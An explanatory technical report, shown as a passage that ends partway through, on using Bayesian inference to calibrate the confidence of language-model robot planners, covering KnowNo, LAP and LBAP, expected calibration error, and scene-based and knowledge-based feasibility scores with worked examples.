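# Bayesian inference for calibrating the action confidence of language-model planners

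## Why a robot planner needs a confidence it can trust

Bayesian inference can correct the probabilities that a language model assigns to a robot's possible next actions. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it is given. Since about 2022, roboticists have used these models as planners. A person gives an instruction in ordinary language, the model lists a few possible next actions with a probability for each, and other software turns the chosen action into movement. The robot uses these probabilities to decide whether to act or ask a person for help, but they often differ from the actions' actual success rates. Bayesian inference treats them as starting estimates and revises them using evidence about the scene and about which actions are possible and safe.

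The method comes from Mullen and Manocha at the University of Maryland. In *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (2024), they multiplied each option's probability by a score for how possible and safe the action is. They adapted this idea from SayCan, an earlier planner that weighted actions with trained value functions. In *LBAP* (2025), they recast the calculation as Bayesian inference.

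### A coffee cup that is not there

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every token it knows a probability of coming next (the next-token probability), and it writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole planned step $y$, made of tokens $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_k$, is the product of these, as Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, write it:

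$$p(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_{i-1})$$

This formula represents the room the robot is in only as additional text, usually a list of objects that the robot's perception software has recognised.

Suppose a user asks a robot for "my coffee cup", and the room holds a cup, a mug, a cat, a table and a couch. The model might write four options: pick up the mug, go to the table, pick up the cup, or pick up the coffee cup. The last option matches the user's words best, so a model trained to continue text may well favour it, although none of the objects in the room is listed as a "coffee cup". Mullen and Manocha use a similar example and class "pick up coffee cup" as a hallucination caused by the user's phrasing. The user probably means the cup or the mug, but the instruction is ambiguous between them.

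Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model produces with too much confidence. They attribute its persistence partly to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. In a planner, the falsehood may be an object that nobody has seen or, as Ren and colleagues note, a call to a motion command that does not exist. According to *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, hallucination in robot planning often leads to overconfident plans that may be unsafe or may not do what the user wanted.

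### Enough help, and no more than enough

A robot that is unsure can ask for help. Ren and colleagues want it to ask for enough help to reach a success rate that the user has chosen, and no more. Either aim is easy to meet on its own, since the robot would rarely go wrong if it asked about everything and people answered correctly, and it could avoid unnecessary requests by never asking.

In trials where a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, the arm had the right plan 41% of the time when it never asked for help. The KnowNo system aimed for 75% and reached 76%, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

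KnowNo decides when to ask the user for help by conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labelled examples. Its guaranteed success rate holds even when the model's probabilities are poor, but poor probabilities can make the system ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues ran KnowNo with two further models on a set of kitchen tasks, without a physical robot and with a target success rate of 85%. Both met the target, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5, against 67% with an instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM 2. One would expect a difference in this direction if GPT-3.5's probabilities were worse, though some of it may arise because GPT-3.5 was the worse planner.

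Ren and colleagues call the aim of reaching the chosen success rate "calibrated confidence". The rest of this report uses "calibration" in its older, statistical sense.

### What calibration means, and how to measure it

A planner is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its frequency of success: of the actions to which it gives 0.8, about 80% succeed. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

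$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's top choice, $Y$ is the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ is the probability the model gave its choice. Calibration describes a long run of decisions. If the model gives a single action a probability of 0.8, the action either works or fails, and neither outcome proves the number wrong.

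Calibration matters because any rule of the form "act if confidence is above some level" relies on it. Kalai and colleagues propose grading language models' exams so that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then beats "I don't know" on average only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. With $t$ at 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. The same threshold applies to a robot that can ask for help instead of acting, if a wrong action is nine times as bad as a right one is good and asking carries no penalty. If its planner reports 0.95 confidence but is right only 70% of the time, the robot will act under this rule and average 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points per action, whereas asking every time would score 0.

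Nobody can check the definition at every value of $p$ with a finite number of trials, so the usual measure groups predictions into bins by confidence. For each bin $B_m$ one takes the average confidence, conf, and the share of correct predictions, acc. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

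Take an invented planner that has carried out 100 actions, and sort them into three bins of equal width.

| Confidence | Actions | Average confidence | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.60 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.23. Actions with higher confidence do succeed more often, so the planner's confidence is informative, but it is far too high in every bin. Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest gap, here 0.30, when the stakes are high. That seems sensible for a robot that handles knives or stoves.

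A planner can rank its options well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose two planners rank the same option first on each of 100 tasks, and that option is right on 70 of them. If one planner always gives its top option a confidence of 0.70 and the other always gives it 0.99, their expected calibration errors (ECEs) are zero and 0.29. A robot that acts only when confidence is above 0.8, and otherwise asks for help, would ask on every task with the first planner. With the second, it would never ask and would make 30 mistakes.

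A planner that reports 0.70 confidence on each of 100 tasks and gets 70 right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in telling which 30 it will get wrong. For a robot to ask for help only rarely, its confidence must be calibrated and must also separate easy cases from doubtful ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) does not reward that separation. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a model that is usually right can get a low ECE just by reporting high confidence everywhere, and that the result also depends on the number of bins. The standard form of ECE, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains step by step, also considers only the top choice, whereas a robot deciding whether to ask about the cup or the mug needs a sensible probability for the runner-up too.

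Real networks do become less calibrated as they improve in other ways. Guo and colleagues compared a small, old image classifier with a much deeper one on the same images. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. For language models, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after the initial training on text and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers. These plots cover one model from 2023, so they are little guide to the size of the error today, but they suggest why a planner built on a finished commercial model can't assume that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

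### Wanted, feasible, successful

"Right" has so far covered several different things, and for a robot they come apart.

An option is *wanted* if it is what the user meant, *feasible* if the robot can carry it out safely in this scene, and *successful* if the robot tries it and it works. Picking up the mug is feasible, but the user may have meant the cup. Picking up the coffee cup sounds like what the user wanted, but it is not feasible if the list of objects is complete. The robot may also correctly choose the cup and then drop it. Putting a metal bowl in a microwave, an example from Ren and colleagues, would be easy for a robot but is not feasible in this sense because it is unsafe.

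The probability that all three hold is a product in which each factor takes the earlier ones as given:

$$P(\text{wanted}) \times P(\text{feasible} \mid \text{wanted}) \times P(\text{successful} \mid \text{wanted, feasible})$$

Suppose the three values are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9. Their product is about 0.77. A planner that reports 0.9 in such cases is calibrated about what users want, but it overestimates how often they will get it.

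Ren and colleagues measured part of this difference by counting correct plans and completed tasks separately. In the toy-food trials, 76% of KnowNo's plans were correct and 74% of the tasks were completed. The gap was larger on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where the two methods that asked for help both had 87% correct plans but completed only 76% and 75% of the tasks. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the text given to the model fully describes the objects and the robot can execute any action the planner proposes.

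Mullen and Manocha define the combined score in their Bayesian method as the probability that an option is what the user intends. In the abstract of the later version, they claim that the method better aligns the model's confidence with "the probability of success". These are different quantities, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

### Bayes' theorem

The rule behind the correction is much older than robots. Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, worked on it in an essay that appeared after his death, in 1764. It says how far a piece of evidence $E$ should change the probability of a hypothesis $H$. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) recommends for reasoning from effects back to causes, it reads

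$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E \mid H) + P(\neg H)\,P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

where $\neg H$ means that the hypothesis is false.

Medical screening is the usual example. Suppose 1% of the people who come to a clinic have a disease, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. A patient tests positive. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before considering the test result, here 0.01 for illness and 0.99 for health. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, here 0.90 for illness and 0.05 for health. Likelihoods belong to different hypotheses, so they need not sum to 1. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.009 for illness and 0.0495 for health. Dividing each by their total, 0.0585, makes them sum to 1 and gives the *posterior*, the probability after considering the test result: about 0.15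 for illness and 0.85 for health.

So a patient who tests positive on a fairly good test is still probably healthy. The result raises the probability of disease fifteenfold, but that probability was very low to begin with. At a specialist clinic where 20% of the patients have the disease, the same positive result gives a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 0.82, so the patient probably has the disease.

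With more than two hypotheses, the denominator has one term for each. For the robot, every option on the list is a hypothesis about what the user wants, and the absence of a coffee cup in the room is evidence. A clinic can find its prior by counting patients, but nobody has counted how often people who ask for a coffee cup want the mug, so the robot's prior has to come from the language model.

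## The prior: probabilities read from the model's choice of letter

In KnowNo, Ren and colleagues turned planning into a multiple-choice question after finding that the probability of the words describing a step was a poor measure of confidence. The model receives its own suggestions labelled A to E, and the probability it gives to each letter serves as its confidence in the corresponding option. Mullen and Manocha kept this format and used the letter probabilities as the prior that their method corrects.

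### The trouble with whole sentences

Each additional token multiplies a sentence's probability by at most 1. Suppose a model gives each token a probability of 0.8. A step of five tokens then gets 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and a step of ten tokens gets 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. "Pick up the cup" would be about three times as probable as "pick up the cup that is on the table", even if there is only one cup and both sentences describe the same action.

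The usual repair is to average over the length. Ren and colleagues tried perplexity, which for a step $y$ of $k$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity means a likelier sentence per token. Both steps above get 1/0.8 = 1.25, so length no longer decides between them.

Ren and colleagues compared letter probabilities, raw sentence probabilities and perplexity as confidence scores on simulated tasks with coloured blocks and bowls. They set the same target success rate of 85% for each score, so a score is less useful if it makes the planner ask for help more often.

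| What the instruction leaves unclear | Variance of option length | Help rate with letters | With sentence probability | With perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object (attribute) | 1.52 | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Which position (spatial) | 2.81 | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| How many objects (numeric) | 8.51 | 79% | 100% | 100% |

On the numeric tasks, where option lengths varied most, both sentence scores kept about four options on average, and the robot asked for help every time. Three kinds of task are too few to separate the effect of length from that of other differences between the tasks. But perplexity, which adjusts for length, did no better than the raw product, so length can't be the only cause.

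Part of the explanation is probably that one plan can be worded in many ways. For example, "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer after opening it" describe the same plan. These sentences split the plan's probability between them, so a plan with many natural wordings can look less likely than a plan with only one. Sampling many sentences and grouping them by meaning would address this, but it requires running the model many times. A letter is always one token long and represents the plan regardless of its wording.

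### Two prompts and five letters

KnowNo calls the model twice. The first prompt contains a few worked examples from other scenes, followed by the objects in the current scene and the user's instruction. The model continues the prompt with four possible next steps, and the worked examples steer it towards steps that differ in meaning as well as wording. The software then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and labels them A to E.

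The second prompt repeats the scene and the instruction, shows the labelled list, and asks which option is correct, with a single letter as the answer. The model doesn't have to write anything at this point, because the software reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. Some probability usually goes to tokens that are not among the five letters, so the letters need rescaling to sum to 1:

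$$p^*(y^i) = \frac{P(\ell_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j} P(\ell_j \mid x)}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the letter beside option $y^i$, $x$ is the whole second prompt, and the sum runs over the five letters. For the request for "my coffee cup", the result might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Letter | Option | Probability as next token | Option-letter probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pick up the mug | 0.18 | 0.20 |
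| B | go to the table | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| C | pick up the cup | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| D | pick up the coffee cup | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| E | an option not listed here | 0.045 | 0.05 |

Without the last option, the probabilities of the other four would sum to 1 even if all four were wrong. A prompt from Ren and colleagues shows how easily all four can be wrong. The robot stands at a counter with a top drawer and a middle drawer, and the user asks it to put the Coke in "the drawer". The model's options include the top drawer and a bottom drawer that the scene description doesn't mention, but not the middle drawer. If the user means the middle drawer, "an option not listed here" is the only right answer. When that answer is in KnowNo's prediction set and the robot asks for help, the person can supply the missing action.

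The robot can't supply a missing option by itself, because reweighting the listed options can't add a new one, however good the evidence. The first prompt therefore limits everything that follows, and stronger models don't always handle it better. Mullen and Manocha found that GPT-4-Turbo frequently asked for clarification instead of writing options, which limited the success rate that any later scoring could reach.

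### A prior that has already seen the room

In the clinic example, the prior was the chance of illness before the test. An option letter's probability is a less clear-cut prior because it depends on the whole second prompt: the instruction, the list of objects, the other options, their order and the wording of the question. Since the probability already depends on the list of objects, checking the option against the same list later may count that information twice.

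How much this matters depends on how well the model used the list. Mullen and Manocha observe that models invent objects even with the list in the prompt, especially objects named in the user's instruction, so the later check can still add information. The letter probabilities are a "prior" in that they come before the check, but they don't show what the model would have predicted about the user without information about the room.

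An option's probability also depends on what else is in the list. If the list contained both "pick up the cup" and "grab the cup", the two would split the probability that either would have had alone. The same happens when several different actions would all please the user. One of KnowNo's test instructions is to bring something to drink, with a Red Bull, a Pepsi and a bottled tea on the counter, and any of the three counts as correct. A model that understood this perfectly might give each letter one third, which would be far too low as an estimate of each action's chance of success. The number makes better sense as the chance that an option is *the* right answer, assuming there is only one.

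When an instruction is ambiguous, the model's biases affect which option it favours. In KnowNo's kitchen tasks, a user who mentions "the drawer" is equally likely to mean either of two drawers, so a calibrated planner would split its confidence about evenly. Yet in one example from Ren and colleagues, the prediction set contained only the top drawer, so the robot acted without asking. The user did want the top drawer, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers.

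### Letters, wording and later training

Models can also prefer a letter regardless of the option it labels. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was biased towards D and E and against A and B, which probably accounts for part of its high help rate on the kitchen tasks. Suppose a model has no preference between the cup and the mug but doubles the weight of whichever option is labelled D. If the cup is D, its probability is 0.67 and the mug's is 0.33. If the two options swap letters, the mug's probability is 0.67 and the cup's is 0.33.

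Shuffling the options stops this bias from favouring the same kind of action on every task, but it doesn't reduce the error in each decision. Asking again with the options in a different order and averaging each action's probabilities would reduce that error, though each extra order needs another query. The GPT-3.5 result dates from 2023, and a newer model may be biased towards other letters or hardly biased at all. The order of the options is arbitrary, so a developer can check for bias by shuffling them and seeing whether each action's probability changes.

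The worked examples in a prompt are another arbitrary choice. KnowNo's developers told Mullen and Manocha that they had matched the examples to the task, using a different set for each kind of ambiguity. Mullen and Manocha used one set for all kinds, reasoning that a robot can't know in advance which kind it will meet. They tried several sets and kept the best, but report that results changed little as long as the examples were reasonable and covered every kind. This is mildly reassuring, but it concerns overall performance and is only weak evidence about how much any one probability moved.

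The later stages of a model's training can distort the letters as well, and a short calculation shows why. Initial training penalises the model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the right answer to some kind of question is A in 60% of cases and B in 40%. A model that gives A the probability $p$ and B the rest pays an average penalty of

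$$-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.6$, so the model does best by reporting the true frequency. Ren and colleagues point to this property as a reason why letter probabilities may be good approximations.

Reinforcement learning works on a different quantity. If the model earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, its average reward is

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

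which is largest at $p = 1$. The model earns most by always answering A, and its probabilities then no longer show that B is right in 40% of cases. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which limits the shift.

This account fits the GPT-4 plots that Kalai and colleagues reprint, which show a loss of calibration on questions in the same multiple-choice format as KnowNo's. On the kitchen tasks, Ren and colleagues saw no significant difference in performance between PaLM 2 and its instruction-tuned version. Both asked for help in 67% of cases, and the tuned version had smaller prediction sets, with 1.86 options on average against 2.22. This result is only weak evidence against the pattern in the GPT-4 plots, because instruction tuning need not involve reinforcement learning.

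Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on the planner's own tasks, has had limited success in improving its choice of letter. Ren and colleagues tried it with GPT-3, but the model overfitted even with thousands of examples. Mullen and Manocha fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on the step that scores the options. Help rates fell by less than 5% on average, but the robot asked for help more often on kinds of ambiguity that they had kept out of the training data. This is a serious weakness because a home robot will often meet requests that its developers didn't foresee.

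### Token probabilities against actual success

These results measure help rates and biases, not how often an action succeeds when the planner gives it a probability of 0.8. The closest measurement comes from a different kind of robot model, the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands directly, without listing options first. Many of these models write their commands as tokens, so each command comes with probabilities, much as a letter does.

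Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether those probabilities match success. In OpenVLA, one of their four models, a command consists of seven tokens: six describe the arm's movement and one opens or closes the gripper. For each of the $D$ tokens the model picks the likeliest value $k$, and the confidence is the average of the probabilities of the values it picked:

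$$c = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_k \, p_k^{(d)}$$

The model's confidence was recorded before the robot's first movement, and the robot then attempted the whole task. The tasks came from LIBERO, a simulated set of household jobs such as placing a bowl on a plate or putting soup in a basket. There were 22 combinations of model and task suite, counting compressed versions of OpenVLA, and each had 500 attempts. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.046 to 0.381 across these combinations.

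| Model | Task suite | Success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct | Object | 94% | 0.046 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 88% | 0.060 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 97% | 0.162 |
| NORA | Object | 96% | 0.210 |
| OpenVLA | 10 (includes two-object tasks) | 53% | 0.381 |

If OpenVLA was overconfident at every level on the last suite, its average confidence was about 0.91 while it failed nearly half the time. UniVLA and NORA were mostly underconfident. A model that succeeds 97% of the time can be only slightly overconfident on average, so an error of 0.162 means that its confidence was generally too low. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the cause is the design of these two models, since their tokens are compressed codes for movements and the probability of a code may have little to do with success.

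The method of combining token probabilities also matters. Across the four models, the plain average gave a mean ECE of 0.137, against 0.145 for the geometric mean, the usual correction for length, and 0.270 for the least certain token alone. But for MolmoAct, the least certain token worked best, with an ECE of 0.083 against 0.116 for the plain average. The mathematics doesn't determine which rule turns token probabilities into a probability of success, and the best rule seems to vary from model to model.

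Calibration also improved until the robot was about halfway through a task, then levelled off or worsened. Late in a failed attempt, a model can be confident in its next movement even though it has already knocked over the bottle. A token probability measures only how likely the model considers the next token, so experiments are needed to establish any connection with the final outcome.

Zollo and Zemel offer two remedies, one of which uses the sensitivity to wording. They had another language model rephrase each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the confidence over the rephrasings, while the robot still acted on the original instruction. The rephrasings had the same meaning, but OpenVLA's first movement exactly matched its movement for the original in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the suite, although the differences were small on average. Averaging cut OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088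 to 0.053 on the Spatial suite and from 0.151 to 0.116 on the Goal suite. It barely helped the other three models, and MolmoAct's ECE rose slightly, from 0.113 to 0.114. The extra queries can run in parallel, so they mainly add computation.

Zollo and Zemel's other remedy adapts Platt scaling, a standard method that replaces a confidence $c$ with $\sigma(\alpha c + \beta)$. Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to past successes and failures. They fitted separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each of the seven parts of a command, because the ECE of one part could be twice that of another. Using a fifth of the attempts for fitting, they beat ordinary Platt scaling in every setting they report, by almost 20% in some cases.

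These experiments were all run in simulation, with models already fine-tuned for the tasks, and the authors warn against applying the results to real robots. The figures also don't transfer to planners, because choosing between a cup and a mug involves a different uncertainty from deciding how to move an arm. But ECE differed eightfold between combinations of model and task, so one can't assume a new planner will have a good value. Platt scaling would also work on letter probabilities, given enough labelled decisions. Multiplying those probabilities by a feasibility score needs no labels, but without them nothing ensures that the result matches actual outcomes.

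### When the model keeps its probabilities hidden

Everything so far assumes that a developer can read the letter probabilities. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can, but with a commercial model it depends on what the company's interface returns. Interfaces often return no probabilities for reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer and now do much of the harder planning.

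In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says that no reasoning model has offered token probabilities since o1-preview, OpenAI's first. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces the error message that users get when they request these probabilities from models in the GPT-5 series. Some users there did get them from GPT-5.1, probably because OpenAI allows them for some of these models when reasoning is switched off. These are users' reports about one company's models, and interfaces change often, so a developer would have to test the model at hand.

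Access alone would not solve the problem. Suppose a reasoning model argues its way to the cup in 60% of runs and to the mug in the other 40%, and by the end of each run it is 99% sure of the letter. A developer who reads the letter after a single run sees 0.99. The probability that KnowNo's format is meant to capture is an average over the possible trains of thought $r$:

$$P(\ell \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(\ell \mid x, r)$$

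For the cup this gives 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. Turning the reasoning off makes the letter probability usable again, but it then comes from a planner that answers without reasoning first.

The simplest substitute for letter probabilities is to ask the model how sure it is. Ren and colleagues had a model list the letters that might be correct, and on the tasks with unclear positions this reached only 35% success. *Introspective Planning* (2024) retrieves worked reasoning from similar past tasks, then asks the model for the best option and all other possible plans. The robot asks for help if more than one is valid. Both methods produce a set of options without probabilities, so someone would have to decide how much weight each option gets before applying Bayes' theorem. A model can also state a percentage for each option, but those percentages need checking against outcomes as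 much as letter probabilities do.

*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robots Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* instead trains small networks to predict uncertainty from features of the language model, with separate estimates of how clear and how familiar a task is. On kitchen and tabletop tasks, the paper reports estimates closer to actual outcomes than those of existing methods. The method requires training data and access to the features, which usually means running the model oneself.

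Sampling needs neither, because the developer only asks the same question many times and counts how often each letter comes back. Ren and colleagues tested a version with 20 runs, each with different worked examples in the prompt. It did well at moderate success rates but took 20 times the computing. The estimates are still rough. If the true share of a letter is 0.8, the standard error after $n$ independent runs is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / n}$, which is 0.09 for 20 runs, and reducing it to 0.03 takes about 180. Estimates are least reliable for rare answers. An option that the model would choose 5% of the time has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of never appearing in 20 runs, which makes its estimated prior zero. Ren and colleagues saw this happen to correct options. Under Bayes' theorem, an option with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the robot finds in the room, which the developer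 can prevent by giving every option a small minimum probability.

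## The evidence: what the scene shows and what the model knows about the world

The letter probabilities come from a model that has the list of objects in its prompt but may not have used it. LAP therefore gives each option a second number, a feasibility score from 0 (impossible or unsafe) to 1 (possible and safe). Mullen and Manocha propose three versions of this score. The context and perception scores use scene grounding, comparing the option with what the robot perceives. The prompt score uses world knowledge, which it gets by asking a language model another question. None needs training, unlike SayCan's value functions, and a developer can use one alone or multiply several together.

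### The context score: looking the objects up

The context score reuses the list of objects from the planner's prompt, so it needs no further call to any model. A program picks out the objects named in option $y^i$ and looks each one up in the set $\mathcal{O}$ of perceived objects:

$$a_c^i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every object named in } y^i \text{ is in } \mathcal{O} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

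In the room with a cup, a mug, a cat, a table and a couch, "pick up the cup", "pick up the mug" and "go to the table" all score 1. "Pick up the coffee cup" scores 0, although the model's letter probabilities favoured it.

This works as long as the list is complete and correct and the option uses the same names as the list. Otherwise the score can be wrong in either direction:

| What went wrong | Perceived list | Option | Context score | Score it should get |
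|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | cup, table | pick up the cup | 1 | 1 |
| The software missed the cup | table | pick up the cup | 0 | 1 |
| The option uses a synonym | cup, table | pick up the mug | 0 | 1 |
| The software invented a kettle | cup, table, kettle | pick up the kettle | 1 | 0 |

The more objects an option names, the more likely a missed detection is to give it a false zero. Suppose the software detects each object present 95% of the time, independently of the others. An option that names one object then gets a false zero in 5% of cases, and an option that names two, such as "put the sponge in the bowl", gets a false zero in almost 10% (1 − 0.95²).

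A zero is also too strong a conclusion to draw from a missing entry. People who ask for a coffee cup usually have some reason to think there is one. Say they are right 90% of the time, and the software lists a coffee cup in 95% of the rooms that have one and 2% of the rooms that don't. If the list has no coffee cup, the probability that one is there anyway is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.31$$

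The context score would be 0. Azran, Navat and Keren address a similar problem in planners that convert images into yes-or-no facts about the world. Because a robot that sees only part of its surroundings has to act on uncertain estimates, they use a vision-language model to supply probabilities for these facts. A simpler fix would be to add a third value, "unknown", that makes the robot look again before it drops the option.

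Mullen and Manocha mostly avoided missed detections by giving the planner a correct list of objects, as earlier work had done, so their main results can't show how well the context score works when the detector makes mistakes. They name perception as the main limitation of their methods.

A synonym does harm only when no other option names the same action with the listed word. Suppose the list has "cup". If the model writes both "pick up the mug" and "pick up the cup", scoring the mug option zero only removes a duplicate, but if the model writes only "pick up the mug", the zero removes the right action.

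A user's wording can cause this kind of mismatch. In the tabletop tasks from KnowNo, an instruction may call a bowl a "container" or a blue block "navy", and an option that copied the user's word would score 0. The context score did slightly better than the other two on these tasks, so false zeros were probably rare there, perhaps because the model used the list's words in its options. But the table held only three blocks and three bowls, and a home has many more objects with many more names.

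One fix is to compare words by meaning instead of spelling. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The Bayesian model in *evaluating semantic representations in multimodal word grounding* uses embeddings to link words to the things in a scene, because existing models struggle with synonyms. Embeddings that depend on the surrounding sentence, such as BERT's, gave better accuracy than FastText's, which are fixed for each word. But words with different meanings, such as "Coke" and "Pepsi", can also occur in similar contexts, and a robot that accepted one for the other would sometimes bring the wrong drink. A context score based on similarity would therefore avoid some false zeros but give some mismatched words a high score.

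### The perception score: going back to the images

A list of objects hides the software's doubts, because a barely visible cup and an obvious one both appear on it as "cup". The perception score recovers some of that information. It uses an open-vocabulary image model, which can look for any object that a person describes in words. Mullen and Manocha mention CLIP and ViLD as examples. The image model receives the camera images $s$ and the $n$ objects named in the option, and the score is the average of the probabilities it returns:

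$$a_{perc}^i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(o_j \mid s)$$

The one exception is that the score drops to 0 if the image model places an object where the list already has a different one. A "coffee cup" in the same spot as the listed cup is probably that cup under a second name, and the rule stops one object from supporting two options. The test is intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 10 by 10, one shifted sideways by 2, share an area of 80 and cover 120, which gives 0.67.

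The overlap rule also penalizes harmless synonyms. If the list has "cup" and the option is "pick up the mug", the image model may correctly give "mug" a score of 0.9, but the overlap rule then cuts it to 0. The perception score helps with missed detections but not with synonyms.

Averaging the objects' probabilities can also overstate the chance that an action is possible. For "put the coffee cup on the table", suppose the probability of being present is 0.96 for the table and 0.10 for the coffee cup. The average is 0.53, but the robot needs both objects, and the probability that both are there is 0.96 × 0.10, or about 0.10, if the two are independent. With the average, naming more objects that are certainly present makes an absent one matter less. Neither the product nor the smallest of the probabilities has this fault.

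The probabilities also depend on which other labels the image model is given. CLIP scores how well each text matches a picture, and users normally rescale these scores to sum to 1 across the texts supplied. If those texts are only the $n$ objects in one option, their average is always $1/n$, whatever the picture shows. "Pick up the coffee cup" names one object, so it would score 1 even in an empty room. A developer therefore has to add other labels, such as common household objects or "background", and the choice of labels will somewhat affect the score. ViLD has a built-in background category.

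Even with sensible labels, the probabilities may be badly calibrated. The image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested was overconfident, and it only had to name the main subject of a picture. A robot also has to find objects that are small or half hidden. In LAP, Mullen and Manocha measured help rates and success rates, but not how often objects assigned a given probability were present.

Measuring the image model's calibration would take a few hundred labelled pictures of rooms. A developer would ask the model about both present and absent objects, then compute the expected calibration error (ECE) as for any other prediction. The choice of absent objects matters a great deal because almost any model will reject a bicycle on a kitchen counter, while the planner's mistakes tend to involve plausible objects, such as a coffee cup beside a mug.

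Mullen and Manocha had LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, write the list of objects for 20 kitchen scenarios. In four of them, it listed objects that weren't there. The context score can't catch this error, since an invented object is on the list, but Mullen and Manocha found the perception score very useful for screening such objects out. Otherwise, the context score still performed better. Four out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 44%, and LLaVA is now an old model. Still, these results are a reason to use the perception score when a language model writes the list.

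### The prompt score: a metal bowl and a microwave

Suppose a metal bowl, a plastic bowl and a microwave are on the counter, and the user asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave. Both bowls are on the list and easy to see, so scene grounding can't distinguish the two actions. Choosing between them requires knowing that metal can spark in a microwave, a fact that appears many times in a language model's training text.

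For the prompt score, the software gives a language model the list of objects and one option, followed by the question "Is this possible and safe given the provided knowledge of the scene?" Worked examples at the start of the prompt show that the answer should be "True" or "False". The score is the normalised probability of "True". If only those two answers count, and $x$ is the whole prompt, this is

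$$a_{pr}^i = \frac{P(\text{True} \mid x)}{P(\text{True} \mid x) + P(\text{False} \mid x)}$$

A model that gives "True" 0.04 and "False" 0.76 as the next token produces a score of 0.05.

The table below adds an option with a glass bowl, which the planner has invented. The numbers are made up. The perception score is based on assumed image-model scores of 0.90 for the metal bowl, 0.86 for the plastic bowl, 0.10 for the glass bowl and 0.96 for the microwave, and on the assumption that nothing overlaps.

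| Option | Context score | Perception score | Prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| put the metal bowl in the microwave | 1 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 1 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| put the glass bowl in the microwave | 0 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

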